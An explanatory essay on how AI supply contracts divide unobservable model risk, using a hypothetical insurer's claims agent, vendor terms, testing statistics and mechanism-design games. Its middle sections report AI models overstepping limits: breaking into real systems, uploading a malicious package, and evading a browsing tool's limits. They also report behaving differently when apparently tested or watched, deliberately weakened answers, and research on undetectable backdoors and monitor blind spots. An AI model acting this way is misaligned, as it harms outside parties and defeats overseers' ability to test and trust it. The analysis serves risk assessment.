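# AI contracts when neither vendor nor buyer can observe model risk: warranties, audit rights and liability caps

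## The contract, the parties and what cannot be observed

In an AI supply contract, one company provides an AI model, or an agent built on one (a model that takes actions, such as sending letters or making payments), and another company uses it in its own business. The contract sets a price and divides responsibility for what may go wrong. Dividing responsibility is harder than in most purchases because a model's behaviour shifts with its inputs and its maker can explain that behaviour only in part. A company buying a boiler, by contrast, can draw on decades of failure records and on inspectors who know what a bad weld looks like. Neither party to an AI contract can say with much confidence how likely the model is to cause a serious loss, and a court later examining such a loss would usually know less than either of them. Economists have studied this kind of contract since the 1980s, mostly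 with factories and suppliers in mind, and their tools apply fairly well to AI.

### The parties and the claims example

Suppose an insurer wants an AI agent to settle household claims by checking each one against the policy and paying or refusing it. The company that supplies the agent is the vendor, whether it trained the underlying model itself or built on someone else's. The insurer is the buyer, which statutes often call the "deployer". The agent also affects people outside the contract, such as a policyholder whose valid claim for a burst pipe it refuses. The policyholder has a contract with the insurer but not with the vendor, and had no say in how the two companies divided the risk.

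Fixed, invented figures make it possible to compare one contract term with another. The agent is worth $1.2m a year to the insurer before the fee, and the usual fee is $0.5m. A serious failure, say several thousand wrongful refusals before anyone notices, costs $10m. Its probability in any year is

p0 − v − b

where p0 is the risk before either company does any safety work, v is the reduction the vendor achieves (by training, testing and monitoring) and b is the reduction the buyer achieves (by human review, payment limits and the like). Each further reduction costs more than the last: the vendor's work costs 100v² and the buyer's 300b², in millions of dollars. The model may be one of the safer kind, with p0 at 0.07, or of the riskier kind, with p0 at 0.22. The chances are 0.8 and 0.2, which gives an average of 0.10. "Model risk" means both things together, the chance of a harmful failure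 and the size of the loss.

The efficient benchmark is the amount of safety work that would be worth doing if everyone could see everything and a court could enforce it. Each company should continue until the last bit of risk reduction costs as much as it saves. For the vendor, that means 200v = 10, so v is 0.05, at a cost of $0.25m. For the buyer, 600b = 10, so b is about 0.017, at a cost of about $0.083m. Together, these efforts reduce the average probability of failure from 10% to about 3.3%, and the sum of expected loss and safety costs from $1m to about $0.67m.

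The insurer's position depends heavily on work done at the vendor's offices. If the contract leaves the whole $10m with the insurer, and the insurer does its efficient share, it gains about $0.28m a year when the vendor also does its share. If the vendor does nothing, the insurer loses about $0.22m a year and would have done better not to buy the agent.

### What an alignment obligation can be about

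In AI research, "alignment" means getting a system to act as the people responsible for it intend. An alignment obligation is a contractual duty meant to help achieve this. The duty might concern the system's behaviour, with the vendor promising that the agent will never pay out more than $20,000 without a human signature. It might concern process, such as running an agreed set of test claims before every update. The vendor might also owe disclosure, such as notice within three days of any serious fault that another customer reports, or a set response to failure, such as restoring the previous version within a day if the insurer asks. The buyer can owe such duties too, for example to assign a trained claims handler to every refusal above a certain sum.

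Some of these promises are much easier to prove than others. A payment of $25,000 without a signature leaves a record that any arbitrator can read. A promise to test "thoroughly" leaves test logs, but expert witnesses can disagree about whether the logs show thoroughness. A promise that the agent's yearly chance of serious failure is below 5% leaves almost no evidence, because one year's outcome, good or bad, is compatible with both low and high risk.

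### Observable, verifiable, or neither

Contract economists call a fact *observable* if the contracting parties know it, and *verifiable* if one of them could prove it to a court or arbitrator, so that a contract term can depend on it. A fact can be observable without being verifiable. The insurer's claims managers and the vendor's engineers may all have watched the agent become erratic on flood claims after an update, and privately agree that the risk has gone up. But an arbitrator a year later would see a selection of transcripts chosen by each side's lawyers. A clause that halves the fee "if the risk of serious failure exceeds 15%" would therefore be useless to the insurer, even if nobody at either company doubted that the condition had been met.

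Applied to the level of risk, the distinction gives three cases.

| Who knows the risk | In the claims example | The difficulty for the contract |
|---|---|---|
| One party knows | The vendor's tests show p0 is 0.22; the insurer still assumes 0.10 | The vendor gains by keeping quiet, so the terms must draw the secret out or protect the insurer from it |
| Both know, a court cannot check | After a pilot, both companies know p0 is 0.22 but could not prove it | They can bargain over the fact, but no term can depend on it |
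| Neither knows | Both companies put p0 at 0.10 on average and cannot tell which kind of model they have | There is no secret to draw out, and no agreed fact to bargain over |

The last row, symmetric ignorance, is the subject here. It is an idealisation, because a vendor knows more than its customer about how it trained the model, and an insurer knows more about its claims. But a company can know many facts about a model and still be unable to estimate the probability of serious failure from them, and vendors of today's models seem to be in roughly this position.

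Each company knows how much safety work it has done but mostly cannot see what the other has done. This problem of hidden effort remains even when neither side has private information about p0. If the insurer does its efficient share, a vendor that also does its share has about a 97% chance of getting through a year without a serious failure, compared with about 92% for a vendor that does nothing. The insurer therefore learns almost nothing about the vendor's effort from a year without a serious failure. It learns more from a failure, which is two and a half times as likely if the vendor did nothing. But a diligent vendor can also fail if its model is of the riskier kind, and a vendor that did nothing will claim to be in that position.

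### Incomplete contracts and mechanism design

Lawyers call a contract incomplete when it is defective or uncertain on some material point. Economists use the term more broadly, for any contract that does not set out rights, duties and remedies for every situation that could arise. By that standard practically every contract is incomplete, because people cannot foresee every contingency, writing down even the foreseeable ones costs money, and some that are easy to describe are impossible to prove. The claims contract has all three problems. Its drafters cannot list every way an agent might misread a policy, and the parties could write the most important quantity, p0, into a clause but could never prove its value.

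Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore built the modern theory of such contracts, starting with a 1986 paper by Grossman and Hart. According to this theory, when a contract doesn't cover a situation, someone still has to decide what happens, and the party with that authority has the stronger position in any renegotiation. The prospect of renegotiation affects how much each side is willing to invest beforehand. A vendor that expects to lose half the benefit of its safety work in renegotiation has less reason to do the work. For an AI agent, the relevant authority is the right to pause, update or withdraw the model in situations the contract doesn't cover.

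Mechanism design starts with the desired result and looks for rules that would produce it, assuming each party will use what it knows to its own advantage. The rules may cover who has to report what, who pays whom after which event, and who gets to choose. In the claims example, the desired result is v = 0.05 and b = 0.017, and the task is to find payments and duties that would lead a self-interested vendor and insurer to choose those values without being observed. Economists have argued since the late 1990s over how far such rules can make up for facts that no court can observe.

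### What standard AI contracts contain

Most AI contracts are less elaborate than this. *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, a 2025 guide by Mack published through CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal informatics, compares a sample of AI vendors' contracts with ordinary software-as-a-service agreements (contracts for software that customers rent over the internet), using data from TermScout, a company that rates and certifies contracts. Liability caps, which limit what the vendor can owe, were about equally common in both groups, at 88% for AI vendors and 81% for software services generally. AI vendors promised much less, however. Only 17% of their contracts warranted that the product would conform to its documentation, against 42% for software services generally, and 17% committed the vendor to complying with all applicable laws, against 36%. A third of the AI vendors offered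 to indemnify customers (cover their costs) if an outsider sued over intellectual property.

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because Mack does not give the number of AI contracts, name the vendors or report the size of any cap, although the guide asserts that the caps fall below industry norms. All the AI percentages above would fit a sample of just 24 contracts. If the sample was that small, the difference between 88% and 81% is meaningless, but the gap on documentation warranties is probably still real.

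The large model vendors publish their standard business terms, so for them there is no need to rely on percentages. In the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement, OpenAI warrants that its services will conform "in all material respects" to their documentation, and otherwise supplies them "as is". It gives no assurance that outputs will be accurate or that it will correct defects. As the vendor writes the documentation, it also decides how much the warranty is worth. Liability stops at what the customer paid in the twelve months before the event, with exceptions that include gross negligence and wilful misconduct. (The gross-negligence exception does make the vendor's care matter legally, but only for a customer who can prove how little care there was.)

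A newer version of the agreement took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that archives companies' terms. The site's automated summary of the text, last captured in October 2026, gives the same twelve-month cap. OpenAI's version for US government customers, approved on April 30, 2026, also keeps the documentation warranty and the cap, but the cap does not apply to fraud or to death or injury caused by the vendor's negligence.

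Anthropic promises less about the product. Its *Commercial Terms of Service*, which ConductAtlas dates to June 17, 2025, contain no documentation warranty. The company warrants little more than its authority to sign, and disclaims any promise that outputs are "accurate, complete or error-free". Liability is again capped at the fees of the previous twelve months. The cap applies to negligence claims as well as contract claims and, unlike OpenAI's, has no exception for gross negligence. Anthropic does commit to complying with the laws that govern its provision of the service. The customer is responsible for complying with the laws that govern its use of the service, which for an insurer would presumably include the rules on fair handling of claims.

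Both vendors accept one substantial risk outside the cap. If a third party sues the customer for infringement of intellectual property, the vendor will defend the claim and pay, subject to a list of exclusions. Neither vendor extends this protection to harm caused by a model, so an insurer sued by a policyholder over a wrongful refusal would have to cover the cost itself. OpenAI's ordinary commercial agreement also requires customers to indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to the applications they build on its services, and the cap does not apply to that duty either. The government version omits this clause.

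The buyer is also mostly responsible for checking the model's behaviour. Anthropic makes customers responsible for judging whether outputs suit their use and whether a human should review them first. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on November 13, 2026, go further for agent features by making the customer responsible for the actions an agent takes on its behalf and for supervising it in proportion to the risks. OpenAI will send customers an independent auditor's report once a year on request, but the report covers security controls, not the model's behaviour.

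Under terms like these, the insurer in the claims example could recover at most $0.5m of a $10m loss, or 5%. If the failure came three months into a first contract with monthly billing, the limit would be $0.125m. The insurer would also first need a breach or some other legal ground for its claim, which is hard to find where the vendor has promised nothing about the model's behaviour. These terms probably make the vendor less willing to spend money on safety, though the effect depends on what else the contract contains.

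Published terms are opening positions, and large customers often get better ones. TermScout reported on its company blog that 34% of 586 vendor drafts of general software contracts included a documentation warranty, with or without exceptions, compared with 68% of 90 negotiated contracts. About 95% of customers' own drafts asked for one. The doubling is only a rough guide to what bargaining achieves, because the negotiated contracts were not necessarily the same deals as the drafts, and customers with the leverage to negotiate probably differ from those without it. The warranty is also a fairly modest promise, since a vendor can agree to match its documentation even if the documentation doesn't give the rate at which the agent will refuse valid claims.

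## Why neither side can see the risk

The vendor is assumed to know no more about the risk than the insurer does, mainly because serious failures are rare and rare events leave little evidence. The vendor has the training records, the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and often the logs of many customers, but even these contain little evidence about rare failures.

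### What a clean test record shows

Suppose the insurer runs the agent on n past claims and finds no wrongful refusals. If the true failure rate is p and the claims are independent, the chance of this clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally rule out any value of p that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n.

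A clean record over 3,000 trials is therefore still consistent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 wrongful refusals in a million decisions. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that. Lowering the bound to 1 in a million takes three million clean trials. If a claims handler paid $60 an hour needs ten minutes to check each result, checking 3,000 trials costs $30,000 and checking three million costs $30m, three times the loss from the serious failure in the claims example.

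The yearly risk p0 is even harder to test, because each year of use supplies only one trial. If neither company does any safety work, the safer kind of model has a 93% chance of getting through a year without a serious failure, and the riskier kind has a 78% chance. The insurer initially puts the chance that its model is the riskier kind at 20%. One clean year lowers that to about 17%. Getting it below 5% takes nine clean years in a row, and AI vendors replace their models long before then.

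A vendor with twenty similar customers collects twenty customer-years of experience each year, but these may provide much less evidence than twenty independent trials. The customers all run the same model, so one fault may hit many of them in the same week.

### Tests drawn from other conditions

The 3/n bound holds only for claims made under conditions like those of the test claims. Suppose the agent misreads a clause about storm surge, and the clause matters in 1 claim in 10,000 in an ordinary year. A random sample of 3,000 past claims has a 74% chance of including no such claim. Then a coastal storm brings in 60,000 claims, the clause matters in 1 in 20 of them, and the agent wrongly refuses 3,000 households. The test was done properly and its bound of 1 in 1,000 was correct for ordinary claims, but the failure rate after the storm was fifty times that bound.

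Smaller departures also weaken the bound. If the 3,000 test claims are variations on 300 originals, they may provide little more evidence than 300 independent trials, which would raise the bound to 1 in 100. If reviewers notice only half of the wrongful refusals, the bound doubles to 6/n. An update changes the model, so strictly speaking the count of clean trials restarts at zero.

Ordinary software faults escape testing in a similar way. Anthropic engineers described a bug in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, that appeared only in stale sessions. It got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and staff use of the product, and the engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

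### Models that behave differently in tests

A model may also behave differently when something in its input suggests a test. For example, invented claims may have tidier paperwork than real ones, and a model could detect this. Trials with no failures would then put a bound on the failure rate in tests but not in use.

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from an assessment Anthropic published on September 9, 2026, of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described the setting as a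 simulation, despite clear evidence that it was real.

Anthropic then re-ran the models from points within the transcripts, changing the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the setting was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, went ahead with its attack much less often after Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. Being observed also seemed to matter, since Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily under questioning when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

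In a simulated replica of the PyPI case, two newer models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. In a related test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs and the newer models in roughly 30%. The 30% figure is hard to apply to real use. It is too high if models act less carefully in settings they describe as simulated, as their statements suggest. Researchers also worry that models may behave well because they recognise a test, which would make the measured rate too low. Anthropic's replicas don't show how common that is.

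Either way, the insurer can't confidently assume that a test result will hold for its live claims, and the vendor can't do much better. Anthropic's audits before release had found no sign of misalignment this severe. The company says that building evaluations representative of a model's behavior in use is an open research problem.

### Undetectable backdoors

The faults described so far were unintended, but a buyer that has someone else train a model must also consider deliberate ones. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that such a fault can be practically impossible to find. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets the holder of a secret key change a model's output by slightly altering the input. In their example, a bank outsources the training of a model that approves or rejects loans. The dishonest trainer then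 sells applicants a service that changes a few details of each application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the bank's model always approves it.

Their more general construction uses digital signatures, which software companies already use to show that an update is genuine. Someone with the secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, but forging one without the secret key would take an infeasible amount of computation. The trainer builds this check into the model, which treats one part of each input as a message and another as a possible signature. The signature is almost always invalid, and the model gives its normal output. If the signature is valid, the hidden routine replaces that output with whatever the trainer wants. For the claims agent, a signature could be hidden in the fine detail of a photograph of a burst pipe.

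The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. Given that, Goldwasser and colleagues show that any training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that a buyer can't tell apart from the honest one by querying the model. The buyer can't find even one input on which the two models differ, so accuracy tests are no help. (A buyer who could read the model's internals might notice the signature check, because this construction doesn't try to hide it, but still couldn't produce an input that triggers it.)

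Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a stronger result, in which a trainer can hide tampering even from a buyer who has the weights, the architecture and the training data. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data but replaces the random numbers it uses with ones that contain a secret pattern. To distinguish these from ordinary random numbers, the buyer would have to solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. The proof covers only small networks with a single hidden layer, whose first layer of weights is random. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept, and it doesn't establish the same result for large language models.

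The available remedies are partial. A buyer could train the model further to try to disrupt the backdoor, but the signature version can survive any amount of standard further training. Adding random noise to each input and averaging the outputs can block a backdoor if the buyer knows roughly how much the trainer will alter the inputs. The trainer could also prove, with considerable extra computation, that it ran the agreed algorithm with random numbers it did not choose. That works when the buyer specifies the whole procedure and rents only computing power, but an insurer buying a claims agent is mostly paying for the vendor's expertise and couldn't write such a specification.

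A vendor that plants a backdoor knows about it, so in that case the ignorance is not symmetric. But many vendors build on a model that another company trained, and such a vendor, like the bank and the insurer, could not rule out a backdoor. The theorem is also a problem for honest vendors, because a dishonest vendor could match any test result they offer. It does not imply that accidental faults are equally well hidden, since nobody designs those to escape detection. How often auditors find less sophisticated planted faults has to be measured by experiment.

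*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that outsiders who can only slip mislabelled examples into the training data have much less power. If training on such examples is enough to teach the model the attacker's trigger rule, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can repeat the training and recover the rule. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. The result does not apply to the 2022 constructions, which insert the secret through the random numbers or the weights. Kaneko's defender also needs access to the weights and examples of the trigger. An insurer that uses the model over the internet has neither, and the vendor may have no examples until an incident occurs.

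### The false police tip

A developer may also fail to notice what its model has already done. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on October 9, 2026, describes things Claude did on real websites during testing and internal work. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around token and fee requirements to reach data, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the cases it had found so far to have had minimal real-world impact.

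One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On July 18 the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), a blog post that quotes Anthropic's report. The drafters of the claims contract could likewise leave a harmful action off any list of prohibitions.

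*Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A contractual duty to report within three days of discovery would have shortened the 81 days between the tip and the notice by only six. The police had not noticed the tip either, because it had been recorded as spam and no investigator saw it.

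The tip came from an automated internal test and did little damage, so it may be weak evidence of how closely vendors watch agents that handle customers' money. But Anthropic wrote the instructions and ran the test itself, so it had more control than a vendor usually has over an agent in a customer's business.

### What more spending can reveal

With more money, someone would probably have found the false tip sooner, since records of the run presumably existed and somebody had to look through them. Anthropic's search for the earlier break-ins shows how large such a review can be. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. In August it found a fourth incident in that set, dating from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million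 that a first pass had flagged, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Money can also buy larger samples, faster monitoring and test claims drawn from past storms, and the tools are improving. When Anthropic's engineers revisited the stale-session bug with the necessary code available, Claude Opus 4.7 found it, but the previous version, Opus 4.6, did not. If AI could check claims reliably for a few cents each, three million trials would be affordable.

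*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of having AI do a task keeps falling while the cost of checking the result remains tied to human time, and that AI checkers give false confidence because they share blind spots with the systems they check. The argument is theoretical, but Anthropic found an example when it tried new monitors that read a model's reasoning on the earlier break-ins. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. The shared blind spot was not general, since the same monitors caught the other incidents and a separate set, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour.

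Some risks would remain unknown after any amount of testing by present methods. If a model behaves differently in tests than in use, more tests of the same kind only measure its test behaviour more precisely. A backdoor that uses signatures would stay hidden after ten million queries, just as it would after ten thousand. The companies also cannot produce test claims for a situation that neither has imagined, whatever their budget. Enough trials would reveal rare accidental failures, but at present prices the insurer could spend more on finding a failure than the failure would cost.

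### What the companies can know

Many of an AI agent's failures are common and easy to observe. If the claims agent miscalculates the policyholder's excess (the first part of a loss, which the policyholder pays) in 2% of claims, 3,000 trials will produce about 60 errors, enough to place the rate between roughly 1.5% and 2.5%. Both companies can observe that rate, and they can prove it to an arbitrator if they have agreed on the sample and the scoring.

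Even serious misbehaviour is measurable if it is frequent enough. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. If the runs are treated as independent, the underlying rate is between about 11% and 35%. That range is wide and applies only to that exercise under those conditions, but it is enough to rule out a freak event.

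Vendors also usually know more than buyers about why a model behaves as it does. When Anthropic investigated the four break-ins, it could examine the model's internal activity and search its training data back to the Claude 4 series, and no customer could have done either. Anthropic still found no single root cause for the biased reasoning in the Mythos 5 case.

The vendor's information advantage is largest when it has chosen the behaviour itself. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to certain requests without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A buyer testing 3,000 random requests would expect to trigger the restriction about once, and would see only a rather poor answer. A vendor that silently substituted a cheaper model would have a similar advantage. In such cases the vendor knows a specific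 fact that a contract can require it to disclose.

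## Whether reporting rules can replace observation

A duty to disclose can work for a specific fact, such as a silent restriction on a model's answers, because an old email or a former employee may later prove what the vendor knew, but nobody can prove p0 that way. A contract can sometimes depend on a fact that no court could establish, if the parties know the fact and the contract makes it in their interest to report it honestly. If that worked for AI, the vendor and the insurer would need only the right questions and penalties to avoid most of the problems of incomplete contracts.

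### The irrelevance theorem

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, made the strongest case for this view. Their premise is that the parties care about future events only because those events affect their payoffs. The claims contract could therefore set the fee at $0.6m if the agent turns out to be worth a certain amount, and leave the physical details until later. To do this, the companies need a probability for each possible payoff, but not a description of the events behind it. Maskin and Tirole point out that the incomplete-contract literature already assumes this much foresight, since the firms in its models work out how their investments will affect later profits.

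The obvious difficulty is that an insurer that pays according to the agent's value will want to report a low one. Maskin and Tirole show that a contract can make the truth each side's best report. They use implementation theory, the part of mechanism design that studies how to get people to reveal what they know. Under the conditions of their irrelevance theorem, the parties do as well as if they could have described every contingency in advance. One condition is that both parties have learned the state of the world by the time they report.

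If both companies learned from a pilot that p0 was 0.22, a right to return the agent would be enough. At that level of risk, the insurer would lose about $0.42m a year before paying any fee, even with efficient safety work on both sides, so it would return the agent without anyone having to prove anything. Reporting rules matter when the agent is worth using whether the risk turns out to be high or low, and only the price should change.

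### An announce-and-challenge game

Suppose the insurer's engineers have seen enough of the vendor's work to know whether it did its efficient share, but couldn't prove it. With p0 at its average of 0.10 and the insurer doing its own share, the agent is worth about $0.78m a year to the insurer if the vendor did the work and about $0.28m if it did nothing. A fee equal to whichever value applies would earn the vendor an extra $0.5m for work that costs it $0.25m. (A fixed discount agreed at signing could give the insurer part of the gain without changing anyone's incentives.)

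John Moore and Rafael Repullo devised a game in 1988 that can make such a fee enforceable. The version here simplifies an example in Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, and uses the claims figures:

1. The insurer states whether the vendor did the work. If the answer is yes, the insurer pays $0.78m and the game ends.
2. If the answer is no, the vendor can accept $0.28m or challenge.
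3. After a challenge, the insurer pays a $1m fine to an outsider, such as an arbitration body, and may then buy the agent at a test price of $0.5m.
4. If the insurer buys, the challenge succeeds and the outsider passes the $1m to the vendor. If it declines, it goes without the agent and the vendor must also pay the outsider $1m.

By the time of the test, the insurer has already paid its fine, so it buys the agent only if the agent is worth more than the $0.5m test price. Suppose the vendor did the work and the insurer denies it. The vendor challenges, because it will collect $1.5m (the test price plus the fine), compared with $0.28m if it accepts the denial. The insurer gains $0.28m on the purchase but loses $0.72m overall, whereas it would have broken even by answering honestly. If the vendor did nothing, the insurer would decline the test and a challenge would cost the vendor $1m, so the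 vendor accepts the $0.28m.

When both companies think ahead in this way, the insurer answers honestly and neither pays a fine. The court only has to read the messages and enforce the payments, not assess the vendor's safety work.

### What renegotiation does to the fines

The vendor's fine for a failed challenge has to go to an outsider, because an insurer that received it would have a reason to make sound challenges fail. But Maskin (2002) explains in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* that two companies about to hand money to an outsider would do better to cancel the contract and split the money between themselves.

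Suppose the companies split any such gain equally. An insurer that has falsely denied the vendor's work now declines the test, although the agent is worth more to it than the test price. The companies then agree to keep the $2m in fines and use the agent after all, and each gets half of the agent's $0.78m value, or $0.39m. The vendor gets $0.39m for an agent it worked on and $0.28m for one it neglected. The $0.11m difference doesn't cover the $0.25m cost of the work, so the vendor won't do its full share.

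Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of incomplete contracts*, answered Maskin and Tirole with a model that depends on renegotiation and was meant to give contractual incompleteness a rigorous basis. Maskin says that in this model, and in a similar one by Ilya Segal, there are so many possible states that no mechanism leaves the parties better off than having no contract. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, explains that the result requires both parties to be indifferent to risk, unable to use an outsider, and always able to renegotiate after the contract's procedures have ended. Hart calls these strong assumptions and is not very comfortable with them.

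Maskin and Tirole had already answered the last two points. The companies could register the contract publicly and add a clause letting whichever of them reports a side deal collect a large penalty from the other, so neither could safely sign one. They could also replace the outsider with a coin toss. After a failed challenge, the vendor would have an equal chance of paying the insurer a very large sum or receiving the same sum from it. An insurer that doesn't mind risk gains nothing from this on average, so it has no reason to sabotage a sound challenge. A vendor that dislikes risk will avoid making a false one.

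The proof seems sound, but a vendor's board seems very unlikely to approve the clause. Eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole published their mechanism, Hart knew of no real contract that used one, and he concluded that the parties to contracts are not fully rational. A column on Hart's work for the economics site VoxEU gives more weight to the basic insight than to the exact game, noting that mediators already try to establish what a relationship is worth to each side and that contracts regularly specify how the parties will handle later disagreements. Decision rights, Grossman and Hart's answer to incompleteness, do not require such reports.

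### Slight doubt about what the other side knows

The game also works only if each company is sure of what the other knows. Suppose the vendor's work sometimes fails, so that good agents (worth $0.78m) and poor ones (worth $0.28m) are equally common. Each company runs a pilot to find out which kind the agent is. The insurer tests on its own claims and gets the wrong answer once in 10,000 pilots, while the vendor gets it once in 100. Both pilots are far more accurate than any real one is likely to be.

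Suppose vendors expect insurers to report honestly, and a vendor whose pilot showed a good agent hears the insurer report a poor one. One of the two pilots was wrong, and it was much more likely to be the vendor's, so the vendor should be about 99% sure that the agent is poor. It also expects that if it challenged the report, the insurer would decline the test, which would cost the vendor $1m, so it doesn't challenge. But an insurer with a good agent can predict this, so it reports a poor agent and saves $0.5m. Honest reporting therefore can't be an equilibrium here.

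Aghion and colleagues prove that errors with this pattern prevent honest reporting in the game, however small the errors are, and that letting the players randomise doesn't restore even approximate honesty. They also prove that in any game played in stages where the price is meant to follow quality, as it is here, some arbitrarily small doubt about quality will create a bad equilibrium alongside any good one. In their example, the buyer always reports low quality and the seller never challenges. Not every small doubt necessarily has this effect, so a particular contract might avoid the problem.

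The VoxEU column dismisses such objections as "quibbles". That may be fair for the theory of the firm, but the doubts about an AI model's risk are very large. People also seem to play these games badly without any doubt. In the laboratory test reported in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2017), the Moore-Repullo game failed to produce honest reports in a substantial number of cases, even when the players knew the good's value exactly.

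### When neither company learns the state

A robust version of the game still would not reveal p0, because neither company learns it, even after a year of use. The test price worked because an insurer would buy only if its agent was good. An insurer that knows only the average of 0.10 makes the same choice whether the true figure is 0.07 or 0.22. Raising the fines would not help either, because a company can't reveal what it doesn't know.

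The reporting game requires a second informed party who can contradict a false report. The vendor knows its own effort, but the insurer mostly can't see the vendor's work.

Maskin and Tirole describe a further limit that affects evidence about effort. Suppose a worker who tries hard always makes a blue widget, a worker who shirks always makes a red one, and nobody cares about the colour. A contract that mentions colour in advance can pay the worker for a blue widget. If the drafters didn't think of colour, the players' reports in a later game won't reveal it, because they want the same things whichever colour the widget is and so will make the same choices. An AI vendor's equivalent might be a log showing that it skipped the agreed tests on a model it has since retired. This is a good reason to name such records in the contract at the start, even if nobody yet knows what they will contain.

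### Paying the vendor to forecast honestly

Companies that don't know the risk still have beliefs about it, and a contract can ask for those. Suppose the vendor must forecast the probability r of a serious failure in the coming year. Let y be 1 if a failure occurs and 0 if it doesn't, which a court can establish much more easily than a probability. At the end of the year the vendor pays M(y − r)², where M sets the stakes. If the vendor's true belief is q, it expects to pay

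q × M(1 − r)² + (1 − q) × Mr² = M(r − q)² + Mq(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the vendor's forecast. The term before it is zero if r equals q and positive otherwise, so the vendor minimises its expected payment by reporting exactly what it believes. This is the quadratic scoring rule, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts.

A rule that charges forecasters M times the squared error of their forecast works well for weather forecasters, who don't profit from predicting a low risk. AI vendors can. If M is $1m and a vendor believes the risk is 0.10, it expects to pay $90,000 if it reports 0.10 and $98,100 if it reports 0.01. Understating the risk tenfold costs it $8,100, against a fee of $0.5m. If the lower forecast raises its chance of winning the contract by two percentage points, it gains $10,000 in expected fees, which is more than the added penalty.

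The dishonest vendor will usually look better afterwards too. It estimates a 90% chance of no failure, in which case forecasting 0.01 instead of 0.10 reduces its payment from $10,000 to $100. If a failure occurs, the lower forecast raises its payment from $810,000 to $980,100.

Smaller risks are even cheaper to hide. Reporting zero costs the vendor Mq² in expectation, which is $10,000 if the vendor actually believes the risk is 10% and $100 if it believes the risk is 1%. The insurer's expected loss is ten times smaller in the second case, but the expected penalty for hiding the risk is a hundred times smaller. This is a problem for AI contracts because the failures that matter most are supposed to be rare.

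The companies could raise M, but it would have to be about $62m to make the same lie cost $0.5m. An honest vendor would then owe about $50m after a failure, five times the loss itself. A logarithmic rule penalizes very low forecasts more severely. The vendor pays M times −ln(s), where s is the probability it gave to whatever happened. With M at $1m, reporting 0.01 instead of 0.10 costs the vendor about $144,000 in expectation, which is still less than a third of the fee, and it owes $4.6m if a failure follows.

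The problem gets worse if the fee depends on the forecast, as it presumably should. Each percentage point of risk costs the insurer $0.1m a year in expected loss, so suppose the fee falls by $0.1m for each point the vendor reports. Under the quadratic rule, the vendor earns the most by reporting q − 5/M, with M in millions of dollars, or zero if that is negative. At M = 1 it reports zero. The companies would need M = 500 to limit the understatement to one percentage point.

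The parties could do better by designing the fee and the penalty together, but the improvement is limited. Suppose the vendor's total expected earnings are to fall by $0.1m for each percentage point of risk it believes in. For honest reporting to be its best choice at every level of risk, the vendor must be $10m worse off in a year with a failure than in a year without one. That is the insurer's entire loss, and if the vendor covers all of it, its forecast is unnecessary. A vendor's estimate of a small risk therefore deserves little weight unless the vendor will pay a large part of the cost of a failure.

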